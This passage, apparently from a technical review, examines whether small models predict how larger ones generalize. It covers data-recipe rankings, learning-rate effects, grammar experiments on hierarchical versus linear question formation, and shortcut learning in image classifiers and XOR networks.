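The two *E* terms are the lowest losses that models trained on a given dataset can reach, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Changing the pretraining data moved the whole curve. Changing model size, learning rate or weight decay had little or no effect on it. Even replacing a Transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved it only slightly. Models trained on the same data to a similar loss should therefore do about equally well on these tests. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that common architectures might have very similar inductive biases, but leave this for further research.

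Answering that question requires finer measurements than average loss. If one token in a thousand were a conflict input, and following the shortcut raised the loss on those tokens by 2 nats, the average would rise by only 0.002 nats, too little to see on curves like these.

Evidence from unfamiliar data is mixed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between loss on familiar and unfamiliar text in small models from the OLMo family. But *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes eight language models that were further trained on the same records of psychology experiments. Their losses ranged only from 0.509 to 0.537 on the kinds of experiments they had trained on, but from 0.788 to 1.033 on 18 new experiments. Further training had almost removed the advantage of larger models on the familiar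 experiments, but most of it remained on the new ones.

Differences in pretraining probably explain much of the difference between these eight models. The larger ones already did better on both sets of experiments before the further training began, so the models had not all learned the same things before their shared last stage of training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss on the same pretraining data. Similar loss after fine-tuning is a weaker reason than similar pretraining loss to expect similar behaviour elsewhere.

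A model with lower pretraining loss can also do worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, that differ only in weight decay. In one set of three 1-billion-parameter models, the one with a weight decay of 0.1 had the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609. The models with weight decays of 0.3 and 1.0 had losses of 2.621 and 2.706 but did noticeably better after fine-tuning. Someone who tunes a small model for pretraining loss and copies the settings to a larger one may therefore miss the settings that work best after fine-tuning.

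### Individual words and unfamiliar sequences

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared models on individual words rather than averages, using over 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and more than 110,000 tokens of English. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the word-level variation in the models' behaviour: how common a word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. All the models also went through the same phases, matching the statistics of longer and longer word sequences as training went on.

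A small model may therefore be a good guide to how a large one starts learning ordinary text. The heuristics they share are simple and may well include a shortcut. If larger models learn to override that shortcut, the difference could lie in the small part of the variation that the heuristics don't explain, particularly if the override affects only a few words.

*Facts in Stats* (2025) found that model size made little difference to the pattern of failures on unfamiliar sequences. It trained Transformers with 1, 4 and 10 layers on the same kind of data, artificial sequences containing facts, and varied how diverse the surrounding contexts were. With very little diversity, models of every depth failed to recall the facts in new contexts. With moderate diversity, recall was best after intermediate training. High diversity gave the best results, but only after long training. Deeper models mostly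 learned faster. On a separate measure, placing facts in the right position, larger models slowly improved even with low diversity.

### Forecasting the effect of different training data

Developers often use small models to choose training data for a large one. This works as long as the small models rank the candidate datasets correctly, even if they behave differently from the large model.

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained models with 57 million and 760 million parameters on each of ten datasets. Six datasets came from single sources such as Wikipedia, and automatic selection methods produced the other four. For each of six tests, they checked whether the datasets that gave the small model a low loss also gave the large model a low loss. The correlation was high on most tests, although the small models used 175 times less compute. It was weaker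 on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, especially when the small models had 40 million parameters and used 370 times less compute than the large ones.

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the small models' losses predicted the large models' losses even though the small models' accuracy was no better than chance. Loss can reflect a change in the training data when accuracy doesn't, because the change can raise the probability of the right answer without making it the model's first choice.

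Most of these comparisons used average loss, but Khaddaj and colleagues also examined individual test examples. Small and large models' losses rose and fell together across the ten training datasets on the great majority of HellaSwag examples, and less consistently on SQuAD.

One study of image classifiers estimated how much each training example helped or harmed the prediction on a given test image. Estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller than the large ImageNet classifier predicted its outputs almost as well as estimates from a network of its own size. Many of the most helpful and most harmful training examples were also the same across sizes. This is stronger evidence than matching losses that small and large networks learn similar things from the same examples. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, estimates from the large network scored only 0.21 and those from the smaller networks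 at least 0.19, so most of the variation in the large network's outputs remains unexplained.

*DataDecide* (2025) found a similar result for average performance across a larger set of 25 text corpora, using models of up to a billion parameters. The ranking of corpora at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two corpora at a billion parameters about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study used the same training settings for all models of a given size, whatever the corpus. Wang, Wu and colleagues object in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that this doesn't match practice, because developers tune a large model's settings to the data they have chosen.

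Wang and colleagues tested 23 data recipes, which differed in their sources and in how strictly they filtered and deduplicated text. They tuned the large models separately for each recipe. At the usual learning rates, the recipe rankings from small models had a correlation below 0.75 with those from the tuned large models. A slight change in the learning rate could reverse a comparison between recipes. At one common rate, a 125-million-parameter model did better when trained on a web dataset called DCLM than on a more strictly deduplicated version, but at a slightly higher rate it did worse.

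Lowering the 125-million-parameter model's learning rate brought its ranking of the 23 recipes closer to that of a tuned billion-parameter model. The correlation across recipes rose above 0.95 when the rate fell from 3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> to a much smaller value, which the paper gives as 10<sup>−5</sup> in one place and 10<sup>−6</sup> in another.

### Why the best learning rate can give the wrong ranking

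Wang and colleagues explain these reversals with a single step of gradient descent. If η is the learning rate, one step reduces the loss on the test data by about

$$\eta g - \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 h.$$

Here *g* measures how well a step chosen to fit the training data also fits the test data, and *h* is the curvature of the test loss in the direction of that step. Both depend on the recipe. At very low learning rates η² is negligible, so the recipe with the larger *g* does better, but at ordinary rates curvature can reverse that ranking.

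In an invented example, recipe A has *g* = 1 and *h* = 4, and recipe B has *g* = 0.5 and *h* = 1.25.

| Learning rate | Reduction in loss, A | Reduction in loss, B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.0098 | 0.0049 |
| 0.25, the best rate for A | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| 0.4, the best rate for B | 0.08 | 0.1 |

When the learning rate is tuned separately for each recipe, A is better, at 0.125 against 0.1 for B. A team that tried both recipes at a shared rate of 0.4 would choose B. At a shared rate of 0.01, both models train badly, but A still comes out ahead. Perfect learning-rate transfer would not prevent the mistake of choosing B. If the large model had the same *g* and *h* for each recipe, each recipe's best rate would be the same at both sizes, but the comparison at 0.4 would still favour B.

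The argument explains how rankings can flip, but it doesn't guarantee that a tiny learning rate ranks recipes correctly. If A had *h* = 10 instead of 4, its best possible reduction would be 0.05 and B would be better after tuning, but A would still rank higher at a tiny rate. The evidence for using tiny rates comes mainly from the experiments. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for models in which only the output weights are trained, on top of fixed random features, a low enough rate in a wide enough model very probably gives the same ranking as the infinite-width limit.

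A tiny learning rate may also be a poor choice for predicting which rules the large model will learn, because it leaves the small model much less trained than the large one will be. Anything a model learns late, such as an exception that overrides a shortcut, may not have appeared yet in the small model.

### Correlation across datasets and agreement on one dataset

A high correlation across datasets means that changes of data affect small and large models in similar ways. The two can still learn different rules from every one of those datasets. Suppose researchers train a small and a large model on three versions of an ambiguous dataset and count how often each follows the shortcut on conflict inputs:

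| Training data | Small model follows the shortcut | Large model follows the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Version 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Version 3 | 70% | 10% |

The correlation is perfect because both models improve by the same amount from one version to the next. It does not reflect the constant difference between them, which is large enough that on every version the small model usually follows the shortcut and the large one usually follows the intended rule.

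A low correlation can be equally misleading. If both models followed the intended rule about 98% of the time on every version, with small random differences, the correlation could be close to zero even though the models agreed almost completely.

Khaddaj and colleagues' analysis of individual examples has the same limitation, since it compares how losses change across datasets and its examples were not chosen to separate two rules. To find out whether size changes the rule a model learns, researchers would need to train models of several sizes on the same ambiguous data and test them on inputs where the two rules give different answers.

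## Experiments on ambiguous grammar in models of different size

English yes/no questions allow a small-scale experiment of this kind. Speakers form them by moving an auxiliary verb to the front of a statement, so "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" Two different rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which a speaker can find only by grouping the words into phrases.

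The rules disagree when a clause with its own auxiliary follows the subject, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" and the linear rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" Children consistently follow the hierarchical rule. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) recounts Noam Chomsky's argument that this consistency reveals an innate bias, since children probably hear very few sentences that rule out the linear rule. Some linguists dispute that children hear so few.

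Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen built the dataset that most of the neural network studies use. It has 100,000 training examples, generated from a small artificial grammar. In half of them the model has to turn a statement into a question, and the subject never has a clause attached. In the other half it copies a statement whose subject may have one. The model therefore sees sentences like the conflict inputs but never sees the questions they turn into. Most studies test a model on 10,000 conflict inputs and measure how often it starts the question with the main auxiliary. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, and one that guesses among the four auxiliaries scores about 25%.

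This is one of the cleanest available tests of preference under ambiguity. Both rules fit every training question, so neither has the advantage that ink marks gave the skin-cancer classifiers. The rules are known in advance and give different answers on every conflict input. Most of the studies train models from random weights, so a preference can't come from earlier training. Models of nearly every size reach about 100% accuracy on ordinary questions, so a difference on conflict inputs doesn't come from some models being worse at the task. However, the language is artificial and tiny (72 vocabulary items in one version), and the models are small.

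### Depth and training time

Early studies concluded that ordinary Transformers learn the linear rule. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that those studies had stopped training too soon. They trained models with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps, with 10 seeds at each depth. The training loss levelled off after about 10,000 steps, but accuracy on conflict inputs kept rising long afterward. At the best depth, average accuracy was below 40% when the earlier studies would have stopped and eventually reached about 80%.

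Depth also affected which rule the models learned. Murty and colleagues found that conflict accuracy eventually passed 80% in most seeds at intermediate depths, but in few or none for the shallowest and deepest models. Someone who trained only the shallower models would have seen the hierarchical rule become more common with depth and wrongly expected the trend to continue.

The models of different depths all reached about the same training loss. The team tried three learning rates, and the highest, 10<sup>−4</sup>, worked best in every experiment. So the best of the three rates, the training loss and the ordinary answers stayed roughly the same while the rule changed, much as in the two-weight model. But three values are too few to show that the optimum was stable, especially since the best one was at the edge of the range.

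The team also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled combining words into phrases along a tree. Models of the best depth scored highest. But even the models that failed on conflict inputs had internal trees close to the correct syntax, so a network can evidently represent sentence structure without using it to choose the auxiliary.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar rise and fall with depth on a different task. The researchers trained 270 small Transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, a model could answer correctly by checking either that the numbers of opening and closing brackets matched or that the brackets were properly nested. A string such as ")(" satisfies the first rule but not the second. One-layer models never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer models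 learned it more often than three-layer models did.

In the same experiment, weight decay made two-layer models more likely to learn nesting but made one-layer and three-layer models more likely to learn counting. A developer who tested weight decay only on two-layer models would have predicted the opposite of its effect on three-layer models. The conflict inputs were designed to distinguish these two rules, but some one-layer models trained without weight decay followed a third rule on them, looking only at the first bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary inputs, where it often fails.

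### Depth and width in pretrained models

In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) tested how size affects models that have already learned from ordinary text. They fine-tuned published variants of T5, a Transformer from Google, on the ambiguous questions. Each variant changed one dimension of the same base model, so their accuracies showed how much each kind of growth helped. Adding parameters through extra layers had the largest effect, with a fitted slope of 0.70, compared with 0.25 for widening the feed-forward layers and 0.13 for widening the embeddings and hidden layers. These slopes are for producing the entire question correctly, a stricter test than choosing the auxiliary.

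They also pretrained their own models on 5 million words of speech to children or 10 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the accuracy of their eight-layer models in choosing the main auxiliary, averaged over fine-tuning.

| Width | Pretrained on speech to children | Pretrained on Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 62% | 7% |
| 384 | 68% | 35% |
| 512 | 73% | 46% |
| 768 | 61% | 45% |
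| 1,024 | 57% | 26% |

Accuracy rises with width and then falls, but the cause is unclear. The wider models also had larger feed-forward layers and, in most cases, more attention heads. Each model came from a single pretraining run, and the five seeds at each size varied only the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning learning rate was the same at every size, and the paper does not report retuning the pretraining rate. Under conventional scaling, a fixed rate tends to become too high as a network widens, so a poorly tuned rate could explain the decline. Using μP and retuning the rates would help separate this explanation from an effect of model size itself.

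The choice of pretraining text mattered at least as much as model size. The narrowest model pretrained on child-directed speech did better than the best Wikipedia model of any width. With Wikipedia text, the 512-wide model needed a billion words to get more than half of the conflict inputs right. Adding child-directed speech to 100 million words of Wikipedia or other web text did not help, perhaps because the two styles were too different.

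### Runs that split into two groups

The averages in these studies can hide large differences between seeds. In Li and colleagues' study, 79 Transformers trained on question formation all formed ordinary questions correctly but split into a linear group and a hierarchical group on conflict inputs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, examined this split in more detail by training 80 seeds for each configuration of depth and data.

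The experiments varied model depth from three to six layers and kept the width at 512 and the learning rate at 10<sup>−4</sup>. They also varied the copying examples, some of which encouraged the hierarchical rule and some the linear one. The questions stayed ambiguous between the two rules.

| Configuration | Accuracy on conflict inputs across seeds |
| --- | --- |
| 10% of copying examples favour the hierarchical rule | Some runs near 0%, others at 80–100% |
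| 90%, three layers | One group around 70%, with few runs at 100% |
| 90%, six layers | Most runs at 100%, some at 0% |
| 100% | Still two groups, near 0% and 100% |

The three-layer runs did not follow either rule consistently, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to learn one. At six layers, most runs followed a rule consistently, but which rule they followed depended on the seed.

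A pass-or-fail score can create an artificial split, because a small change in probability may turn a wrong answer into a right one. The team therefore repeated the analysis with a measure that changes smoothly, the loss on the conflict inputs. The runs still formed two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group.

In a separate experiment, the team reset the last layers of two pretrained Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and continued training on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When 10% of the data were exam questions, only some of the smaller model's runs learned the answer format, while all of the larger model's runs did. Training loss across 80 seeds did not split into two groups. But these runs differed in ability, whereas both groups in the grammar test had learned a rule that fits the questions.

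### The effect of the copied sentences

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the model the same and changed only the data. They kept the ambiguous questions but changed the statements that the model had to copy. The experiments used six-layer Transformers of width 512, a learning rate of 10<sup>−4</sup> and 50 seeds.

Whether the models learned the hierarchical rule depended on center-embedded sentences, which have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." Without these sentences in the copying examples, none of the 50 seeds learned the rule. When all the copying examples were center-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. Predicting the verb in these sentences requires keeping track of a subject several words back, which is easier for a model that represents phrases. The copied sentences influence which rule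 the model uses to form a question, even though they never show how to form one.

Very small changes to the mixture could have large effects. Replacing 1% of the center-embedded sentences with simpler ones made models much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. Models trained with only 1% center-embedded sentences consistently learned the linear rule, but those trained with none scored near chance and followed neither rule. A small model trained on less data could miss such rare sentences altogether.

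Qin and colleagues also followed accuracy on conflict inputs during training. They saved the model every 2,000 steps and measured instability as the average change in accuracy between one checkpoint and the next:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\lvert \text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\rvert.$$

Runs with low instability ended at 0% or 100% accuracy, regardless of the data mixture. Other runs swung between high and low accuracy, especially when the data contained substantial amounts of both kinds of sentence. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable. With the original dataset, every run first followed the linear rule, and some later moved to the hierarchical one. A model's answer when the two rules conflict can therefore depend on when training stops. This complicates the depth result of Murty and colleagues, because they counted runs that eventually passed 80% accuracy, and a run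 could pass that level and later fall back.

The variety of sentence structures mattered separately from the mixture. With fewer than five structures among the center-embedded copying examples, training was stable, but models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures similar to those they had seen. With between 5 and 20 structures, training was unstable, and with 50 or more, models reliably adopted the hierarchical rule for all sentences. Shrinking the dataset along with the model could move a run between these regimes, which would look like an effect of model size.

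### Which rule is simpler

Networks sometimes prefer the hierarchical rule, which is surprising because moving the first auxiliary sounds simpler than working out the structure of a sentence. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* that the hierarchical rule can be part of a simpler description of all the training text, even if it is not the simpler way to form a question.

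They first compared training objectives, using five seeds for each. Models trained to predict every word, including those in the original statement, averaged about 76% on conflict inputs. Models trained only to produce or classify the answer, or to fill in missing auxiliaries, did worse. For these other objectives, the team varied the depth from 2 to 16 layers and the width from 64 to 1,024, one at a time. The best average was 60%, from a 12-layer model trained to predict only the words of the question, with three of the five seeds scoring 100%. Over these ranges, the objective therefore mattered more than size.

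The argument about simplicity used an easier task, choosing a singular or plural verb. The hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, and the linear rule makes it agree with the most recent noun. The team wrote grammars that generate sentences by each rule and scored them by

$$\log p(G \mid D) = \log p(G) + \log p(D \mid G) + \text{constant}.$$

The first term on the right is higher for grammars with fewer symbols and rules, and the second is higher for grammars that fit the data *D* better. The team also scored a list of memorized sentence types and a grammar that lets any kind of word follow any other. Scores closer to zero are better.

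| Grammar | Simplicity, varied data | Fit, varied data | Total, varied data | Total, narrow data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1,006 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1,235 | −220 |
| Memorized list | −4,567 | −574 | −5,141 | −311 |
| Any order | −58 | −2,297 | −2,355 | −172 |

The varied data contained 120 sentence types. The linear grammar fitted them slightly better than the hierarchical one but needed many more rules, so the hierarchical grammar had the best combined score for fit and simplicity. Transformers trained on this data followed the hierarchical rule almost every time. The narrow data had only 12 sentence types, and the loose grammar scored best on it. Transformers trained on the narrow data showed no preference between the two agreement rules.

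This account may explain why the data matter so much, but Qin and colleagues object that it doesn't explain why the hierarchical rule appears so late or why results differ between seeds. It also can't explain the effect of depth, because the calculation depends on the grammars and the data but not on the network. The weight-decay results suggest that which rule is simpler for a network depends partly on the network.

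Ahuja and colleagues also found that a single model can contain both rules. They took a partly trained model that scored 30% on conflict inputs and switched off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads raised the score to 100%, which left a subnetwork that followed the hierarchical rule. Switching off a different set lowered the score to 0% while keeping ordinary accuracy at 100%, which left a subnetwork that followed the linear rule. Both subnetworks remained for most of the rest of training. When the team added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find the linear subnetwork. With ambiguous data, the model's answer seems to depend on the balance between the two subnetworks, which may be why the seed and the length of training have such large effects.

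### Forecasting when runs split

When runs split into two groups that follow different rules, a forecast should estimate the share of runs in each group, which an average score may not show. Suppose ten small models each choose the main auxiliary on 70% of conflict inputs, while seven of ten large models always choose it and three never do. Both sizes average 70%, but someone who trains another large model should expect a score near 100% or near 0%.

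Estimating a share also takes many runs. If the true share is 80%, the standard error of the estimate is 18 percentage points with 5 runs, 13 with 10 and about 4.5 with 80. Ten seeds at each depth are enough to show that a rule is rare at one depth and common at another, but too few to distinguish shares of 60% and 80%. Few developers could afford even ten runs of a very large model, so they would have to estimate the share from smaller models.

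Extrapolating the share of runs in each group to larger models only works if the smaller models already split into the same groups. The three-layer models formed one group near 70%, so there is no share to extrapolate to six layers. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar change in models trained to add numbers and tested on longer numbers than they had seen. The smallest models all failed. Once the models were large enough for some runs to succeed, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with size, so extrapolating within that range is more reasonable than extrapolating from models below it.

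Examining a particular model after training may improve on a forecast of the share. In the bracket experiment, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that picked out violations of proper nesting in ordinary inputs. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to conflict inputs as well. But switching off individual heads showed that some worked against the rule their presence predicted. The heads therefore help predict what a model will do, but they don't necessarily explain how it does it. This method requires the trained model, so it can't replace a forecast made before training.

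### The missing comparison under μP

None of these studies reports using μP or tuning the learning rate separately at each width. Their models presumably use conventional parameterizations.

| Study | What changed | Learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mueller and Linzen | Depth, width and pretraining text | Fixed at 5 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for fine-tuning |
| Murty and colleagues | Depth | Three values tried, with 10<sup>−4</sup> best throughout |
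| Ahuja and colleagues | Objective, and also depth and width for objectives other than full language modelling | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Qin and colleagues | Data | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Li and colleagues, bracket task | Depth, attention heads and weight decay | 10<sup>−4</sup> |
| Zhao and colleagues, grammar task | Depth and data | 10<sup>−4</sup> |

The closest thing to a width experiment with enough seeds comes from another task in Zhao and colleagues' paper. They trained four-layer models to count, with widths from 64 to 1,024 and 250 seeds at each width, and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. Average accuracy fell and then rose as width increased. Accuracy among successful runs rose steadily with width, so the dip came from a change in how many runs succeeded. But the learning rate was the same at every width, so the experiment can't show whether the dip would remain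 under μP.

It is therefore unknown whether the share of runs that learn the hierarchical rule stays stable across widths when the learning rate transfers. Theory predicts that differences due to initial weights shrink in wide networks, but the runs in Qin and colleagues' study also differed in data order, which can still lead to different results. The hierarchical rule also tends to appear late in training, and Vyas and colleagues found, on other data, that networks of different widths agree less closely at that stage. If width affects how soon networks learn the rule, comparing them at the same training step could suggest that they prefer different rules, even if they would all eventually learn the same one.

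## Experiments on shortcuts and inductive generalization across model size

In the grammar experiments, no training question contradicted either rule. Real training data usually contain a few exceptions to a shortcut, such as a seabird photographed over land in a collection where most seabirds appear over water. A network large enough to memorize these exceptions may do so and keep the shortcut. So whether reliance on a shortcut rises or falls with network size depends partly on how many exceptions there are and which networks can memorize them.

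### Larger networks that memorize the exceptions

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained classifiers of many sizes on two image datasets. CelebA models predict whether a person is blond, and most of the blond people in the dataset are women. Waterbirds models distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and the background usually matches the type of bird. The team divided each dataset into four groups by label and shortcut (gender or background), and recorded each model's error on its worst group. For the large models, this was the rarest group (blond men in CelebA and waterbirds on land in Waterbirds).

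In their main experiments, they reweighted the training loss so that each group counted equally, regardless of size. For CelebA, they varied the width setting of a ResNet from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they computed 1 to 10,000 random features from the output of a fixed pretrained network and trained only a classifier on those features. They also tried plain training and subsampling, which discards examples until all four groups are the same size.

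| Training method | Dataset | Worst-group error, smaller models | Worst-group error, models that fit all the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reweighted | CelebA | 25.6% at width 1 | Rises above 60% |
| Reweighted | Waterbirds | 26.6% with 90 features | 42.4% at best |
| Plain | CelebA | Above 50% | Above 50% |
| Plain | Waterbirds | About 44% | About 44% |
| Subsampled | CelebA | Higher than in larger models | 15.1% |

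The effect of size therefore depended on the training method. Larger models did worse on the exceptions with reweighting, no better with plain training, and better with subsampling. Average error fell with size in all three cases, so it would not have shown this difference. Subsampling makes the groups equal in size, so the shortcut no longer predicts the label and larger models learn the task better. They did well even though subsampling left only 3.4% of the CelebA training data.

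With reweighting, the large networks classified every exception correctly in training but failed on new examples from the same groups, which suggests that they had memorized the exceptions. The small networks could not memorize them, and reweighting increased the loss from errors on exceptions, so the small networks had to learn features that worked for all four groups.

The large networks could have learned those features too. Sagawa and colleagues propose that they didn't because training favours whichever solution requires less memorization. Their synthetic data allow a rough count. Of the 3,000 training points, 300 were exceptions to a nearly noiseless shortcut, so a network that follows the shortcut has to memorize about 300 points. The core feature was noisy enough to indicate the wrong label on about 16% of points, so a network that follows it has to memorize about 480. If the groups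 are balanced, the shortcut has 1,500 exceptions, and the core feature requires less memorization instead.

The effects of model size matched what this count implies. When the groups were balanced, the larger models did better on the worst group than any of the smaller ones. Larger models also did better when the shortcut was sufficiently less informative than the core feature. When the team replaced the shortcut with noise, increasing model size was no longer harmful.

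They made the argument exact for a linear classifier whose input includes a core feature, a shortcut and many noise features. The noise features are nearly unique to each training point, so putting weight on them memorizes that point without affecting others. If the classifier can fit everything, gradient descent approaches the direction of the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights that classifies every point with a fixed margin. For *n* training points, of which *n*<sub>min</sub> are exceptions, the two pure strategies need weights satisfying

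$$\lVert w_{\text{shortcut}}\rVert^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{core}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma^2},$$

where σ² is the strength of the noise features and the γs are constants. The cost of the shortcut grows with the number of exceptions, but the cost of the core feature grows with the whole dataset. They prove that if at most one point in 2,001 is an exception and the shortcut is much less noisy than the core feature, a classifier with enough noise features gets at least two thirds of the worst group wrong. In a comparable case without noise features, reweighted training gets less than a quarter wrong. Reweighting does not help the large classifier because the solution that gradient descent approaches is the same whatever weights the examples have.

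A strong penalty on large weights stopped the large networks from fitting every training point and lowered their worst-group error under reweighting. With this penalty, larger models did better than smaller ones on Waterbirds over the range tested, but a small model still did best on CelebA.

These results clearly show that a small model can be a misleading guide to a larger one. Someone who trained the reweighted CelebA network at width 1 would have wrongly predicted that it would mostly use hair colour at width 96. The experiments predate μP, so a decline in feature learning with width might have contributed to the CelebA result. That decline can't explain the Waterbirds result, because those models used fixed features at every size.

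### New facts about related items

A similar ambiguity arises when a language model learns a new fact. If robins have sesamoid bones, this could be specific to robins or true of birds in general. People told this fact expect sparrows to have the bones too, but are much less sure about whales. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova et al., 2026) tested how far language models of different sizes extend such facts to related items.

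They invented eight entities and arranged them in a tree with three levels of categories, using made-up words so the models could have no prior knowledge of them. Entities in the same lowest-level category shared six properties, more distantly related entities shared four, and the rest shared two. The training text used sentences built from 30 templates to state that particular entities had particular properties, and it never named the categories.

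One entity also had an extra property, the probe, which the text never mentioned for its closest relative. Each of the six entities outside that pair had an extra property of its own as a control. The test was whether the model thought the closest relative more likely to have the probe property than the control properties:

$$\text{induction advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\log p(C_i \mid E),$$

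averaged over 12 sentence templates. *E* is the closest relative, *P* the probe property and *C<sub>i</sub>* the controls. An advantage of zero means that the model extends facts to close and distant relatives alike.

The team resumed pretraining published models for 5,000 steps, with the invented facts mixed into the ordinary text. Four of the 32 sequences in each batch contained these facts, which made up about 2–4% of the tokens. The models learned to extend the probe property mainly to the closest relative. This preference disappeared when the team removed the shared properties from the text, so it came from the pattern of those properties and not the wording.

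Sobotka and colleagues then gave identical facts to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and to OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion. The induction advantage fell with size in both families, most clearly between the smallest and largest models. The smallest model in each family had the strongest preference for the closest relative, and the largest models had a relatively weak one. Each result is an average over three seeds, each with a new set of invented words.

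Longer pretraining had the opposite effect. The team introduced the facts at different points in the original pretraining of the 160-million-parameter Pythia and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. With a few exceptions, the advantage was larger when the facts were introduced later. In many model families, the largest models also train on the most text, so the two effects would work against each other. The experiments varied model size and pretraining length only one at a time.

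Memorization is again the proposed explanation. A large model may store each pair of entity and property so quickly that it gains little from representing what related entities have in common. For a small model that can't store all the pairs quickly, learning the categories may be easier. If so, larger models should memorize the facts faster and generalize from them more slowly. In the Pythia family, larger models did memorize faster, and their induction advantage over the first 1,000 steps was smaller.

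This test is fairly weak. The smaller early advantage is close to the result that needed explaining, and faster memorization could accompany weaker generalization without causing it. A better test would compare models of different sizes at equal memorization, for example by giving the larger models fewer repetitions. If the difference disappeared, speed of memorization would be a more convincing explanation.

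The learning rate is another possible cause, because each model kept the rate from its original training run and the comparison between models did not hold it constant. Each model did use the same rate from every starting point, which makes the effect of longer pretraining easier to interpret. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may simply need more exposure before they group entities into categories. The invented facts appeared in every batch, much more often than a rare fact would in ordinary text. Once they stopped appearing, models forgot both the facts and the categories within a few hundred steps.

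The result concerns the strength of a preference, and a weaker preference can still be in the same direction. It is also unclear whether the larger models failed to form the categories or formed them without using them. The team could reconstruct the tree from internal activations, perfectly for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and almost perfectly for the 160-million-parameter Pythia, but did not report this analysis for the largest models. It is plausible that the larger models formed the categories without using them, because some networks in the grammar experiments represented sentence structure but didn't use it to choose the auxiliary.

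### Why training learns a shortcut first

Memorization helps explain why a large network can keep a shortcut despite exceptions, but not why it learns the shortcut. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves how a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units comes to learn a shortcut.

Each input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The correct label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or (XOR) rule. The third number is a shortcut that equals the label except in a share λ of examples, and the remaining numbers are noise. The shortcut predicts the label by itself, whereas the first two numbers are useful only to a unit that combines them.

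Training goes through three stages. In the first, which is very short, each unit's weight on the shortcut takes the same sign as the unit's effect on the output. In the second, that weight grows exponentially and overtakes all the others. In the third, the network classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, so the gradients are small and the XOR feature stays suppressed. According to the theorem, as *d* grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on the exceptions. Without the shortcut, about the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR.

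The conditions on the theorem matter for comparing sizes:

| Quantity | Condition as *d* grows |
| --- | --- |
| Width | Grows faster than (log *d*)⁵ but slower than some fixed power of *d* |
| Learning rate η | Shrinks faster than 1/(log *d*)³, but not faster than a power of *d* |
| Number of steps | About (log *d*)/η, or slightly fewer if the initial weights are larger |
| Share of exceptions λ | Shrinks faster than 1/log *d* |
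| Batch size | Much larger than *d*(log *d*)⁶/θ², where θ is the initial size of the weights |

The network's output is an average over its units, and the gradients are multiplied by the width. For one hidden layer, this is equivalent to the μP rules for SGD. Within the permitted range, networks of different widths that share a learning rate therefore all learn the shortcut, in a number of steps that doesn't grow with width. The theorem doesn't address which learning rate is best. The two-weight model also showed that strong preferences are the easiest to predict, and the preference for the shortcut is very strong in this problem.

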